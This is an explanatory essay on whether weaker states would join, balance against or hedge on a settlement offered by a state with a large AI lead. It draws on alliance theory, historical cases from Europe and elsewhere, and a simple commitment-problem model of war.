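# Whether weaker states would join, balance against or hedge on an AI leader's settlement

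## What would an AI leader offer, and how could weaker states respond?

An AI leader is a state, or a bloc led by one state, whose AI capabilities are well ahead of everyone else's. The leader and the weaker states would have to decide how to deal with each other. Political scientists have long studied the general problem in work on alliances, security guarantees and the restraint of great powers. Work that applies it to AI is recent, and much of it is speculative.

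Suppose the leader offers to defend a smaller state against attack, respect its borders and leave its government alone. It also offers the state's government, firms and researchers use of its most capable AI models on dependable terms (frontier access). In return, the smaller state agrees to stop training AI models above a certain size and to admit inspectors to its data centres. A settlement is a lasting agreement of this kind on sovereignty, security and access to AI.

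Parts of the offer have already been proposed. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies lead a club whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on chips, among other tools, to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe modelled the proposal on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the same comparison in 2024 for a blunter scheme. In the passage that *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, a coalition of democracies holds military superiority as "the stick" and distributes the benefits of AI as "the carrot" to countries that support its strategy. The offer in the example both gives and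 demands more than O'Keefe's. It includes a promise of defence, which his three commitments do not, and it requires the smaller state to give up frontier development rather than regulate it.

The leader could be the United States or China. Most of the literature assumes the United States because it currently has far more AI computing power. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a race has at most one winner and that nothing guarantees it will be the American side. The logic of the offer is the same in either case, but which other countries have anything to bargain with depends on who leads.

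The offer contains two promises about force. A security guarantee is a promise to defend the smaller state against third parties, usually called extended nuclear deterrence when the leader backs it with nuclear weapons. An assurance is a promise that the leader will not itself harm or subjugate the smaller state. An AI lead can make the guarantee more valuable, because a stronger leader is better able to defend the smaller state, provided it is willing to fight for another country. It can also make the assurance harder to believe, because there is less to stop a stronger leader from breaking it. For example, a Baltic government might be confident that Washington would fight Russia on its behalf but doubt that Washington would stay out of its elections once AI made it possible to interfere unnoticed.

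Smaller states also face two degrees of threat from the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" for the extreme case, in which a state uses an overwhelming AI advantage to undermine another country's survival. Domination is broader: the power to override another state's choices at will, whether or not anyone uses it. A leader that kept all its promises could still dominate, because other states would be independent only as long as it chose to keep those promises. An assurance that weaker states believe therefore removes their fear of being trampled, but they remain dominated unless the leader also gives up some of its power.

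### Joining, balancing and hedging

A weaker state, meaning any state behind the leader however strong it is otherwise, can join the leader's settlement, balance against it or hedge. Alliance theory calls joining "bandwagoning", which means aligning with the stronger or more threatening state. Some states join because they fear they will suffer if they hold out, and others because they want a share of the gains. The two groups may look the same at signing, but the difference should show later. A frightened state has reason to leave when another protector appears, while a state that came for the gains has reason to leave when someone else offers more.

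A weaker state can balance, which means resisting the stronger state. Internal balancing means building up its own strength, with home-grown models and data centres or with more warheads. External balancing means allying with others. We need the historical record to tell which of the two states usually choose, and whether they react to power itself or, as balance-of-threat theory holds, to threat. AI seems to make internal balancing unusually hard. In Segal's pessimistic scenario, frontier models continue to need enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital while AI speeds up its own development, and the middle powers never catch up. A state in that position could still arm itself in other ways, find allies or sabotage the leader's AI projects, though extreme sabotage can be hard to distinguish from preventive war.

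Or it can hedge, which means keeping ties with rival powers and a fallback of its own, so that it does not depend on one side's success or goodwill. Segal describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as doing something close to this. Each looks for an advantage in some part of AI production, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent, to depend less on Washington and Beijing. How much room the AI blocs of 2026 leave for hedging is a separate question. The settlement in the example is designed to make hedging difficult, since a limit on the smaller state's own AI also limits its fallback. A government that wanted to hedge would accept the access and the protection but push to be allowed to train larger models.

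### Four kinds of weaker state

A weaker state's response depends mostly on what it can threaten if it dislikes the terms and what it stands to lose by signing or refusing. Governments differ on both, so it makes little sense to ask what "weaker states" in general would do.

A **nuclear-armed rival** would be China if the United States leads, or the United States if China leads. Russia also counts because of its arsenal. Such a state can threaten to destroy the leader's cities. James Fearon argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that this threat alone makes the state dangerous to invade, even with swarms of drones. The rival also has the most to give up by signing the settlement. If it has an AI programme that might close the gap, the leader's terms would end that programme and the rival's best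 hope of remaining a peer. If it refuses and the gap grows, it may eventually lose its nuclear deterrent as well.

Britain, France and India are **nuclear-armed middle powers**. A middle power has real economic, military or supply-chain weight but cannot match the leader alone. These three can make the same kind of threat as the rival, but with fewer and perhaps more vulnerable weapons. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that Britain and France, unlike China and Russia, have no mobile missile launchers on land. They rely heavily on submarines, which are among the weapons he expects AI to expose. A nuclear threat is also believable only over what Fearon calls "truly vital interests". No one would believe that France would fire missiles because an American company had raised its prices or withdrawn a model. The arsenal protects such a state from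 conquest but does little about its dependence, so the state stands to lose its freedom of action in everything short of survival.

An **ally that supplies the AI industry** gets its leverage from a chokepoint, a supply that others need and cannot soon replace. According to O'Keefe's figures from 2024, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced AI chips require, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricated 90 percent of those chips. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain held other key inputs or intellectual property. These suppliers can threaten to slow the leader down, but the threat weakens with time, because chips already in data centres keep running after deliveries stop and every use of a chokepoint gives the leader a reason to build a substitute. The supplier also risks losing its largest customers, its access to frontier AI and, in Taiwan's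 case, the protection it relies on against a third party. China is trying to build its own semiconductor industry, and if it had pulled ahead in AI, it would very likely have got round these chokepoints already.

Most countries are in the fourth group, **states with little leverage**, though the boundary is not sharp. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts Kenya and Nigeria as "AI middle powers", which it defines as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some leverage over how others deploy their models there, through their markets, regional influence or laws. Its findings suggest that this leverage is slight. Only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the European Union imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models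 evaluated. A state with little leverage can only threaten to take its business and diplomatic support elsewhere, which carries some weight while there are two suppliers but almost none if there is only one. O'Keefe worries that China will make a competing offer with fewer conditions. Segal adds that AI companies themselves could cut a weaker state off over a dispute about tax or content moderation. A ban on training large models restricts these states the least today, since they train none, but it might hold them back considerably in thirty years.

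### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible

How far any of these states could hold out depends on how large a lead can get. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to secure its preferred outcomes against all others and to keep doing so. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a change from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the prospect seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their view that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI "could reshape world affairs on its own terms". It also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months might be enough. Patell and Guest, however, call it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

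Much of the dispute is about nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker must find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, hit its silos before they fire, and intercept whatever survives, all at once. Pimpale argues that this is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building the shield has to spend more than the side building missiles. If automated engineering cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the side building the shield can spend less.

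The illustration, however, depends on a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale thinks a tenfold fall is possible by the mid-2030s, which would only make missile and interceptor equal in cost. His own evidence suggests that even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. Research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would still be roughly 30 to 50 percent of their current level. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale has some reason to expect this, since a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, but it is less certain than the saving on research and overheads.

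Fearon's reply would stand even if the costs did fall. He is writing about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he uses to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence, and he thinks the lagging state would have too many ways to respond. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, randomise its moves so that no intelligence can predict them, and deploy decoys. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small warheads into the attacker's cities in advance. The attacker has one attempt and no way to test the plan. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in the chain of command. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, likewise called nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically powerful states. The summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita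 Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a first strike that is 95 percent effective, which would still leave 5 percent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, enough to do the United States vast damage.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI may well give a country a decisive advantage over one using today's systems, but none over one only slightly behind. The paper allows that a small lead could grow quickly if each system builds a better successor. It adds that a large lead would be hard to maintain because AI companies are thought to be far from able to keep out the best state-backed hackers.

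The sceptics have the easier case on the nuclear question, since the lagging state needs only one surviving means of retaliation and the leader has to block all of them. But Fearon's conclusion covers only nuclear-armed states, not countries such as the Netherlands or Kenya. A leader might never gain a decisive advantage over China and still be able to dominate most other countries, so the dispute is largely irrelevant to them. Stability also depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection as Fearon. A government that expects to lose its deterrent may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

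### The commitment problem

A settlement can fail even if the leader's offer is sincere and both sides would be better off if everyone kept to it. The smaller state makes its largest concession early, when it stops developing its own AI, while the leader's comes later, when it has to keep respecting a neighbour that can no longer hurt it. By then the leader may have more to gain from breaking its word, and others may have fewer ways to punish it. The smaller state can foresee this before it signs. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. Patell and Guest add that the leader's intentions may change along with its power, since governments change hands, so even perfect knowledge of today's president would not show what a later government would do. Other members may also be tempted to break the deal,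 and O'Keefe worries that they could take shared chips and models and then leave. Agreement is still possible. As Patell and Guest observe, an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage can exist, that the leader is close to one, or that it would use one to trample others, and a government with such doubts needs far less reassurance than one that is certain of the worst.

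## Do states usually resist the strongest power or join it?

The best-known answer in international relations is that states usually resist the strongest power. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the standard version of this argument. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own survival, and Waltz thought this makes governments care more about keeping their position than about gaining power. When one state or coalition becomes much stronger than the rest, the others arm themselves or ally with one another. Waltz wrote that "secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side" (quoted in Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994), because the stronger side could hurt them and the weaker side appreciates them more.

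Waltz predicts that states will side against the stronger power whatever that power is like. Even if an AI leader promised to respect borders and share its best models, he would expect other states to line up against it, because it would keep its power whether or not it kept its promises. Only states that were not free to choose would sign a settlement. If Waltz is right, the leader's promises would hardly affect who signs.

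In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Stephen Walt also predicted balancing, but argued that states ally against the state that threatens them most, even if another is stronger. He applied the idea to Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). In this theory, a state's threat depends on its aggregate power, proximity and offensive capability, and on how aggressive its intentions appear. This helps to explain why the coalitions against Germany in both world wars grew so large. States that cared only about the distribution of power should have stopped joining once the anti-German side was ahead. The theory also explains why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union by most measures, because the Soviet army was large, close and equipped to attack.

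Walt still expected most states to balance, for a reason that resembles the commitment problem. "To ally with the dominant power means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence," he wrote in the 1985 article. A state that joins the weaker side needs less trust, because its partners cannot easily dominate it. But in Walt's theory, unlike Waltz's, a leader can make itself less threatening. If it keeps its forces defensive and behaves well, other states may choose not to balance against it or may even join it, so the terms of a settlement matter.

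### What would make an AI leader threatening

Aggregate power is the total of a state's resources. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, writes that military power depends above all on the economy and population. AI could make population matter less, since a country with enough computing power could use software for much of the work now done by engineers, analysts and soldiers. But a lead in AI adds to aggregate power only once the leader has turned it into output or weapons, which may take years. Great resources also attract other states, because a leader that could crush a small country could equally protect it from its neighbour.

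Distance has protected states because armies and fleets lose strength as they travel. It protects them much less against an AI leader. A cyberattack on Chile's power grid takes about as much effort from Shanghai as from Buenos Aires, and a company can withdraw a model from customers anywhere. The United States would lose some of the advantage it has had in Europe and Asia from being an ocean away. But occupying a country still takes troops or machines on the ground, so Vietnam would have more to fear from a Chinese lead than Brazil would, and Canada would have more to fear from an American lead than Poland would.

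Outsiders would find it hard to judge offensive capability, the ability to threaten another state's territory or government without unacceptable losses. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps its owner repair its own systems and break into other people's. Pimpale's missile shield would be defensive, but it would also make a first strike safer for the side that had it. Foreign governments can count tanks in satellite pictures, but a picture of a data centre will not show whether the chips inside are being used to design medicines or plan an attack. A cautious government would probably assume they were being used to plan an attack.

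A settlement most directly affects the last component, perceived intentions. A leader that publishes limits on its military use of AI, and keeps to them in a dispute where breaking them would have helped it, gives other governments some evidence about its aims. Its demands are evidence too. A leader that insists on everyone else giving up large models may only want to prevent accidents or terrorism, but a state that wanted to rule the others would make the same demand. Under Amodei's scheme, a country outside the coalition would see "the stick" before any of the benefits, so it would have little reason to think the coalition friendly.

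Walt did not say how much weight each component carries, and he thought the weights varied from case to case, so the theory may be too flexible. One could explain Japan's acceptance of an American settlement by saying that American intentions looked good, or its refusal by saying that American offensive capability looked dangerous. The theory is more useful for comparing two leaders, or two policies of the same leader, than for predicting what a single government will do.

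### Why some states join the stronger side

Walt thought bandwagoning more likely when a state is very weak, when it has no credible allies, or when a war is nearly decided. A state as weak as Kenya would be relative to an AI leader adds little to a coalition against that leader but may suffer heavily for joining it. The availability of allies depends partly on whether a second country still supplies capable AI models. Walt's conditions leave open whether resistance becomes pointless once the leader passes a certain level of power.

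Several of Walt's critics instead explained alignment by the weaker state's domestic politics. Deborah Larson argued that a shaky regime may align with a great power to stay in office, since this can end foreign subversion, undermine domestic rivals and bring in economic aid. Steven David described "omnibalancing", in which rulers appease one adversary to deal with a more dangerous one, often at home. An AI leader would have a lot to offer such rulers, including surveillance systems, and they might accept a bargain that their citizens would refuse. Schweller reviews these critics and thinks Walt can answer them. States with feeble institutions are weak states, which Walt expects to bandwagon anyway, and a ruler who appeases a foreign power to survive a coup is still responding to the worst threat he faces.

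Walt found that American and Soviet economic and military aid to the Middle East during the Cold War had relatively little effect on alignment by itself, which casts doubt on any plan to win support with frontier access. Frontier access might work better than that aid did, because a single AI leader would have no competitor. A Cold War government could often get from one superpower what the other refused, as Egypt did when it moved from the Soviet to the American side in the 1970s. But access would then be as much a means of pressure as a gift, and the leader could not be sure that the governments it supplied were friends.

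Schweller objects to Walt's choice of cases. Walt defined bandwagoning as aligning with the source of danger, and he studied only countries that faced a significant external threat. His results therefore could not include states that faced no such threat and joined a rising power to gain something. Schweller argues that such states are common, because balancing is burdensome and most governments would rather avoid it, while joining the winner usually requires little and may bring rewards.

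European history has plenty of examples of states joining the strongest power. In June 1670 Charles II of England agreed to attack the Dutch alongside Louis XIV of France, in return for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden abandoned an alliance against France to join the same war in 1672. Napoleon strengthened Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states at the expense of the tiny ones, and they willingly joined his Confederation of the Rhine in 1806. A year later he defeated the Russian army at Friedland, then offered Tsar Alexander I an alliance and control over Finland and European Turkey, and Alexander accepted.

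Schweller argues that a state's choice depends most on whether it is satisfied with the existing order. Satisfied states join the coalition that defends it, even when that coalition is the stronger one, and dissatisfied states join a rising power that promises to change it. When the British ambassador urged Stalin in 1940 to help restore the European balance of power, Stalin replied that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany. An American AI leader and a Chinese one would therefore probably attract different countries. Japan and the Netherlands have done well under the present order and have reason to back a leader that would preserve it. A government that has spent years under American sanctions might join China willingly.

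Schweller's examples show that states often joined for profit, but he doesn't count cases, so they don't show that joining was more common than balancing. Most of the states that joined also wanted land, which they could then hold with their own soldiers. Access to frontier AI lasts only while the leader keeps providing it, so it is a less secure reward and joining for it is riskier. Even the bargains over land depended on how the leader behaved afterwards. Schweller thinks the coalition against France, which had twice as many troops as France by February 1814, would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

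The historian Paul Schroeder objected more broadly in *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994) that many European governments since 1648 had neither balanced nor bandwagoned. Some hid from the threat by declaring neutrality or keeping quiet and hoping another state would deal with it. Prussia, for instance, stayed out of the wars against France from 1795 to 1806. Others allied with a powerful state to restrain it. Britain tried something like this in 1826, when it agreed on a joint policy with Russia towards the Greek revolt, partly to stop Russia from acting alone against the Ottoman Empire. Russia went to war with the Ottomans anyway two years later.

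An ally might sign an AI leader's settlement for the same reason as Britain in 1826, to get its officials into the meetings where the leader decides what to build and how to use it. Outsiders, and perhaps the leader, would count the ally as a bandwagoner until it began to object. Other governments could hide by signing nothing, criticising nothing and buying whatever models they could get.

Defenders of Waltz can reply that a state in hiding may only be waiting for a better moment. Prussia joined the coalition against Napoleon in 1813, after he had taken a third of its territory and nearly half of its subjects, and it recovered. But a state that hides from an AI leader for ten years may find the gap too large to close, so it is less reassuring for AI than it was for nineteenth-century Europe that balancing coalitions often formed late.

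### Testing the prediction on land, at sea and outside Europe

Jack Levy and William Thompson studied how great powers treated the strongest state over five centuries. *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005) reports that great powers systematically balanced against a land power that came close to dominating the continent. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) reports that great powers did not balance against leading land powers that were weaker than this. So even in Europe, where Waltz's theory does best, a state could be the strongest without provoking a coalition.

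In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared how concentrated power was in the global maritime system with how often the great powers formed coalitions and how many states joined them. The more power the leading sea power held, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were. Great powers also allied with it more often than against it, and those alliances were larger.

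Levy and Thompson's explanation is that governments most want to protect their territory and their constitution. A large army can cross a border, seize land and put a new government in power. A sea power has a smaller army and less reason to use it for conquest, since it built its navy mainly to protect and expand trade. Other countries may resent its hold on distant markets and the terms on which it trades, but they fear invasion far more. Norman Angell made the same point in 1915 when trying to explain why the world feared German militarism and not British "marinism". Great powers also had reasons to side with the leading sea power, because it could help them against a dangerous neighbour and they gained from the trading system it ran.

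The result is encouraging for an AI leader, but it has limits. It covers only great powers, and Levy and Thompson say that sea powers generally respected the sovereignty of other leading powers "in more developed areas". Britain, for example, took no territory from France or Russia on the European mainland while it was conquering India. The finding is therefore a better guide to how a leader would treat other large powers, and how they would respond, than to what Kenya could expect. There have also been few leading sea powers. The three that Levy and Thompson name as leading economies, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States, have all been trading states with some form of representative government. A Chinese AI leader would resemble them in its trade but not in its politics. Levy and Thompson caution in their 2007 paper that the European and global patterns of these centuries probably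 do not generalise to other systems.

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) commissioned eight case studies from outside modern Europe for *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*. The cases together cover more than 2,000 years and include ancient Assyria, Greece, Rome, India and China. They found no general tendency towards balance. In some systems several powers coexisted for centuries, while in others one state conquered or dominated the rest.

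The cases show that resistance can fail even when governments want to resist. Each state would rather leave the burden of stopping the leader to the others, and often a state is unsure which of its neighbours is the real danger. Around 200 BC, several Greek states feared the kings of Macedon and Syria and asked Rome for help. They were balancing against the nearest and most obvious threat, as Walt would expect, but they brought in a stronger power that later ruled them. A small Asian state that accepted American AI to protect itself from China, or Chinese AI to protect itself from the United States, could be making the same mistake, or it could be right about which of the two is more dangerous.

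Wohlforth and his co-authors also point out that weaker states often knew what had made the leader strong but could not copy it, because the reforms would have hurt powerful groups at home. Conquest added little to the leader's strength unless it could govern what it conquered. Qin, which unified China in 221 BC, could draw soldiers and taxes from its new lands. An AI leader might find this easier than past conquerors did if its systems could administer a territory with few loyal local officials, although nobody has tried it.

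These findings count against the claim that balances form as a rule. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a *World Politics* review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory but not a weaker one, in which the pressures Waltz described need not produce a balanced system. States may therefore face real pressure to resist a leader and still not form a successful coalition.

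### The coalition that did not form after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any other state. In 1993, Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would rise to counter American power. More than a decade later, Layne conceded that the predictions had been wrong so far. He still thought the reasoning was correct, and suggested that China's rise might gradually be confirming it. Germany and Japan, which had the money to become military rivals, remained American allies.

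In two 2005 articles, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul suggested that scholars had been looking for the wrong kind of resistance. They argued that other states were engaged in "soft balancing", which uses diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to frustrate a leader without confronting it militarily. Their main example was the Iraq War. France, Germany and Russia worked to deny the United States authorisation from the UN Security Council, and in March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops invade from Turkish territory. Pape thought that such cooperation could lead to ordinary military balancing if American policy stayed aggressive.

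Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied that the same events had more ordinary causes. Gerhard Schröder opposed the war during a close German election campaign in which most voters opposed it too. Russia sold weapons to China largely to keep its arms factories in business. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that no one should call such behaviour balancing without showing that a wish to check American power caused it. Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander looked for rising military spending and new alliances aimed at the United States and found little of either. They also could not distinguish soft balancing from normal friction between governments. They argued that most major powers did not feel threatened, because American policy after 2001 was aimed at terrorists and a few hostile regimes.

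The critics have the stronger argument about motives. If a European regulator fines an American AI company, it may want to protect privacy or competition, and it might have fined a European company for the same conduct. To call the fine balancing, we would need some sign that the regulator was worried about American power itself, such as a lighter penalty for a European firm for the same conduct. But motives matter less to the leader than to scholars. If thirty countries refused to host its data centres, the leader would be unable to build there, whatever each country's reasons were.

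There are several explanations for why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Levy and Thompson think there was never a puzzle, since the United States leads at sea, in the air and in space and seeks no territory from other great powers. Walt's theory attributes the absence of a coalition to the country's distance from other powers and to most governments not seeing it as aggressive. G. John Ikenberry gives more credit to the institutions through which the United States limited its own power. All three explanations fit the same case, so we cannot tell from that period which one an AI leader should rely on. If distance was the main reason, AI has already weakened its effect. If the cause was American conduct, a future leader would have to repeat that conduct, and China could in principle do so as well.

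### A feared land power or a tolerated sea power?

Levy and Thompson wrote about armies and navies, so applying their contrast to AI is an inference. An AI leader that mainly sold models and services would resemble a sea power. Other governments might dislike its prices and market power but still prefer trading with it to forming a coalition against it. The resemblance ends if AI lets the leader interfere in how another country governs itself. A navy could blockade Russia's ports but could not choose its government. A state whose ministries, banks and armed forces run on the leader's models has given the leader far more access to its internal affairs than any navy had, even without an invasion. How much a government has to fear therefore depends partly on how it gets access to frontier models. A government that runs a model on its own servers, and can inspect and replace it, has less to fear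 than one that sends its work to the leader's data centres.

Whether weaker states resist also depends on how much the leader needs them. According to *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay on continental and maritime powers, the Industrial Revolution made it far easier to gain power from industry and trade than from wars that destroy wealth. Britain had a selfish reason to leave other large economies intact, because it wanted to trade with them. An AI leader has the same reason as long as it needs foreign customers, lithography machines or minerals. If AI and robots eventually did most of its work at home, it would need other countries much less. Weaker states could then come to fear a leader they had tolerated, even if its government and declared policy stayed the same, and those that foresaw this might resist early.

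Sea powers also attracted allies partly because other states were more threatening. Britain could help its allies against France or Germany, and a Japanese or Polish government that fears China or Russia has a similar reason to accept an American lead in AI. If the leader became strong enough to remove that threat, its allies would need it less, and it would be the only state left for them to fear.

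Governments would still see the same technical lead differently depending on geography. China has land borders with fourteen countries and a long-running territorial dispute with India, so much of Asia would probably see a Chinese AI leader as a land power. Many African and Latin American governments know China mainly as a distant trading partner, and the United States, not China, has sent troops into Mexico and Cuba.

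## Does an overwhelming or fast-growing lead change the answer?

The size of a lead and the speed at which it grows affect weaker states differently. A country that has held half of the world's military power for fifty years is as strong as one that rose from a fifth to a half in three years, but the first country's neighbours adapted to it long ago and have little left to decide. Neighbours of the fast-rising country could still resist, but perhaps only for another year or two, so they have to choose quickly.

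### When resistance becomes futile

Theories of balancing usually expect more power to provoke more resistance. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argued that this holds only over part of the range of power. He measures power as a state's share of all capabilities and security as its probability of survival. A weak state becomes safer as it grows, because it can attract allies and deter rivals. Past a certain share, which he calls the security threshold, more power makes it less safe. Its allies already feel protected and gain little from its extra strength, while its control over them keeps growing, so some of them leave. Neutral states start joining the other side because they fear having to submit to whoever wins. This continues until the leader is so strong that no coalition could defeat it. Beyond that "absolute security threshold",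 the others can only bandwagon, and the leader becomes safer again.

Fiammenghi puts the security threshold at about a third of the military capabilities in the system, a figure he takes from Levy and Thompson's work on European land powers. He treats this as a first approximation and thinks it should be higher where there are only two great powers, as there nearly are in AI. The absolute threshold, beyond which all the other states together are weaker than the leader, should in theory be 50 percent, but he lowers it to about 45 percent because alliances are hard to organise.

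On this view, the number of states that join the leader matters little. Denmark and Saxony sided with Napoleon, but France's survival depended on what Austria, Britain and Russia did. Alliances could also make a state safer than extra strength would. Fiammenghi thinks Germany was safer in 1887, at the centre of Bismarck's system of treaties, than in 1905 or 1908, when it was much stronger. An AI leader might sign settlements with a hundred small countries and still be in danger from one nuclear-armed rival.

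The idea that a large enough lead discourages resistance is older than Fiammenghi's curve. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that a world with one dominant power was both durable and peaceful. According to *Unrest Assured* (2011), he thought the American lead was too large for any state to challenge for many decades. Fiammenghi likewise places the United States beyond the absolute threshold in 2011. He adds that it got there without facing a global coalition, because the Soviet Union had roughly balanced it for decades and then unexpectedly collapsed.

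However, Fiammenghi writes that American power and resolve are not the main reasons why European countries do not balance. When the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, urged them in 2010 to spend more on their armed forces, they declined. They did not see the United States as a threat, and it was already paying for much of their defence. They were content with American power rather than convinced that resistance was futile. Layne also objected, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), that states could have been balancing even though no new great powers had emerged. He pointed to "leash-slipping", in which allies build up enough strength to act without the leader, though they do not expect it to attack them. A French government that paid for its own frontier models might be doing the same.

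Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for the curve. Fiammenghi adds up capabilities as if only the totals mattered, but North Korea's warheads make it very dangerous to invade despite its tiny share of the world's military power. A leader could therefore pass 45 percent and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed state to yield on anything it considered vital. The United States also isn't at 75 percent on Fiammenghi's scale just because it has three quarters of the world's AI computing power, since the scale measures military power.

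A leader between the two thresholds can try to buy off its opponents. Fiammenghi calls such payments subsidies, and his main example is American money for European recovery after 1945. Frontier access would also be a subsidy. Payments can keep the peace while both sides expect to go on dealing with each other. But once the leader passes the absolute threshold, it no longer needs anyone's acceptance and has little reason to pay. Governments that foresee this may stop cooperating earlier, while they can still resist. A promise of access would therefore be hardest to believe just before the leader became unbeatable. AI may ease the problem somewhat, because letting a foreign ministry use an existing model costs far less than rebuilding a continent, so the leader would save less by stopping.

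Fiammenghi's curve doesn't include time. A state can move along it in either direction at any speed, and he mentions only in passing that a hegemon might rise too fast for others to oppose it. The curve therefore doesn't show what weaker states would do if they saw a leader approaching the absolute threshold and expected it to get there soon.

### Why a fast-growing lead is dangerous

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful division should always leave both better off than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explained why they may still fight even when neither is hiding anything from the other. To avoid war, a rising state has to offer its declining rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting today. If that is more than the rising state can hand over at once, it has to promise the rest for later. The commitment problem is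 that the rival does not believe this promise, so it fights while it still has a chance.

A simplified example, which is not Powell's own, shows how this works. An AI leader and a weaker state dispute a good, such as control of the weaker state's technology policy, that is worth 1 in each of n periods. If they fight now, the weaker state wins with probability p and keeps the good in every period. If it loses, it gets none of the good. Fighting lowers its payoff by c whether it wins or loses. If it waits one period, its chance of winning falls to q.

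The most the leader can give the weaker state now is the whole good for this period, worth 1. Afterwards the leader will give it only what it could get by fighting then. That is (n − 1)q − c, or nothing if the sum is negative. The weaker state therefore fights now if

np − c > 1 + max(0, (n − 1)q − c).

Let p be 0.3, q be 0 and c be 1. If the good lasts for two periods, war is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to the weaker state and peace is worth 1, so it accepts peace. If the good lasts for ten periods, war is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and peace is still worth 1, so it fights, although it will probably lose. The weaker state first prefers war when the good lasts for seven periods.

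A small but credible promise would prevent this war. If the weaker state could count on about 11 percent of the good in each of the nine later periods, peace would also be worth 2, and it would have no reason to fight. The leader would keep the other 89 percent and avoid a war, so both sides should want the deal. It fails only because the weaker state has no reason to believe the leader will keep its promise once q is zero. Whether any device could make the promise believable is a later part of the problem.

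The same loss of power need not cause a war if it comes slowly, though the weaker state may still end up dominated. Suppose its chance of winning falls by three percentage points in each period, instead of from 30 percent to zero at once. A war in the second period would still be worth 1.43 to it, so the leader would have to give it at least that much then. Peace today would therefore be worth up to 2.43, compared with 2 for war. The leader can compensate for each later fall in the same way, so the weaker state never fights. But the leader only has to match the falling value of a war, which drops below zero in the sixth period, so from then on the weaker state may get nothing.

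The example also shows why believing the outcome will be permanent makes conflict more likely. As n grows, the weaker state has more to gain from winning, while the most the leader can give it today stays at 1. A government may wait out an advantage it expects to last ten years, but it has much less reason to wait if it expects the advantage to last forever. Talk of a permanent lead is therefore dangerous even when the speaker has peaceful aims. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's hope that democratic military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", and the word "eternal" is unlikely to reassure officials in Beijing.

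A state with almost no chance of winning will not fight, however much it stands to lose. If its chance of winning, p, were 0.02, the good would have to last for more than a hundred periods before war was worthwhile, and if p were zero, no length of time would be enough. Kenya would not attack an AI leader even if it expected the leader to run its economy for the next century. The danger comes from states that can still challenge the lead but expect to lose that ability. China would be the main such state if the United States led. Fiammenghi's absolute threshold is roughly where p gets close to zero for any coalition. A leader approaching that threshold fast might be in serious danger, even if it would be quite safe once past it.

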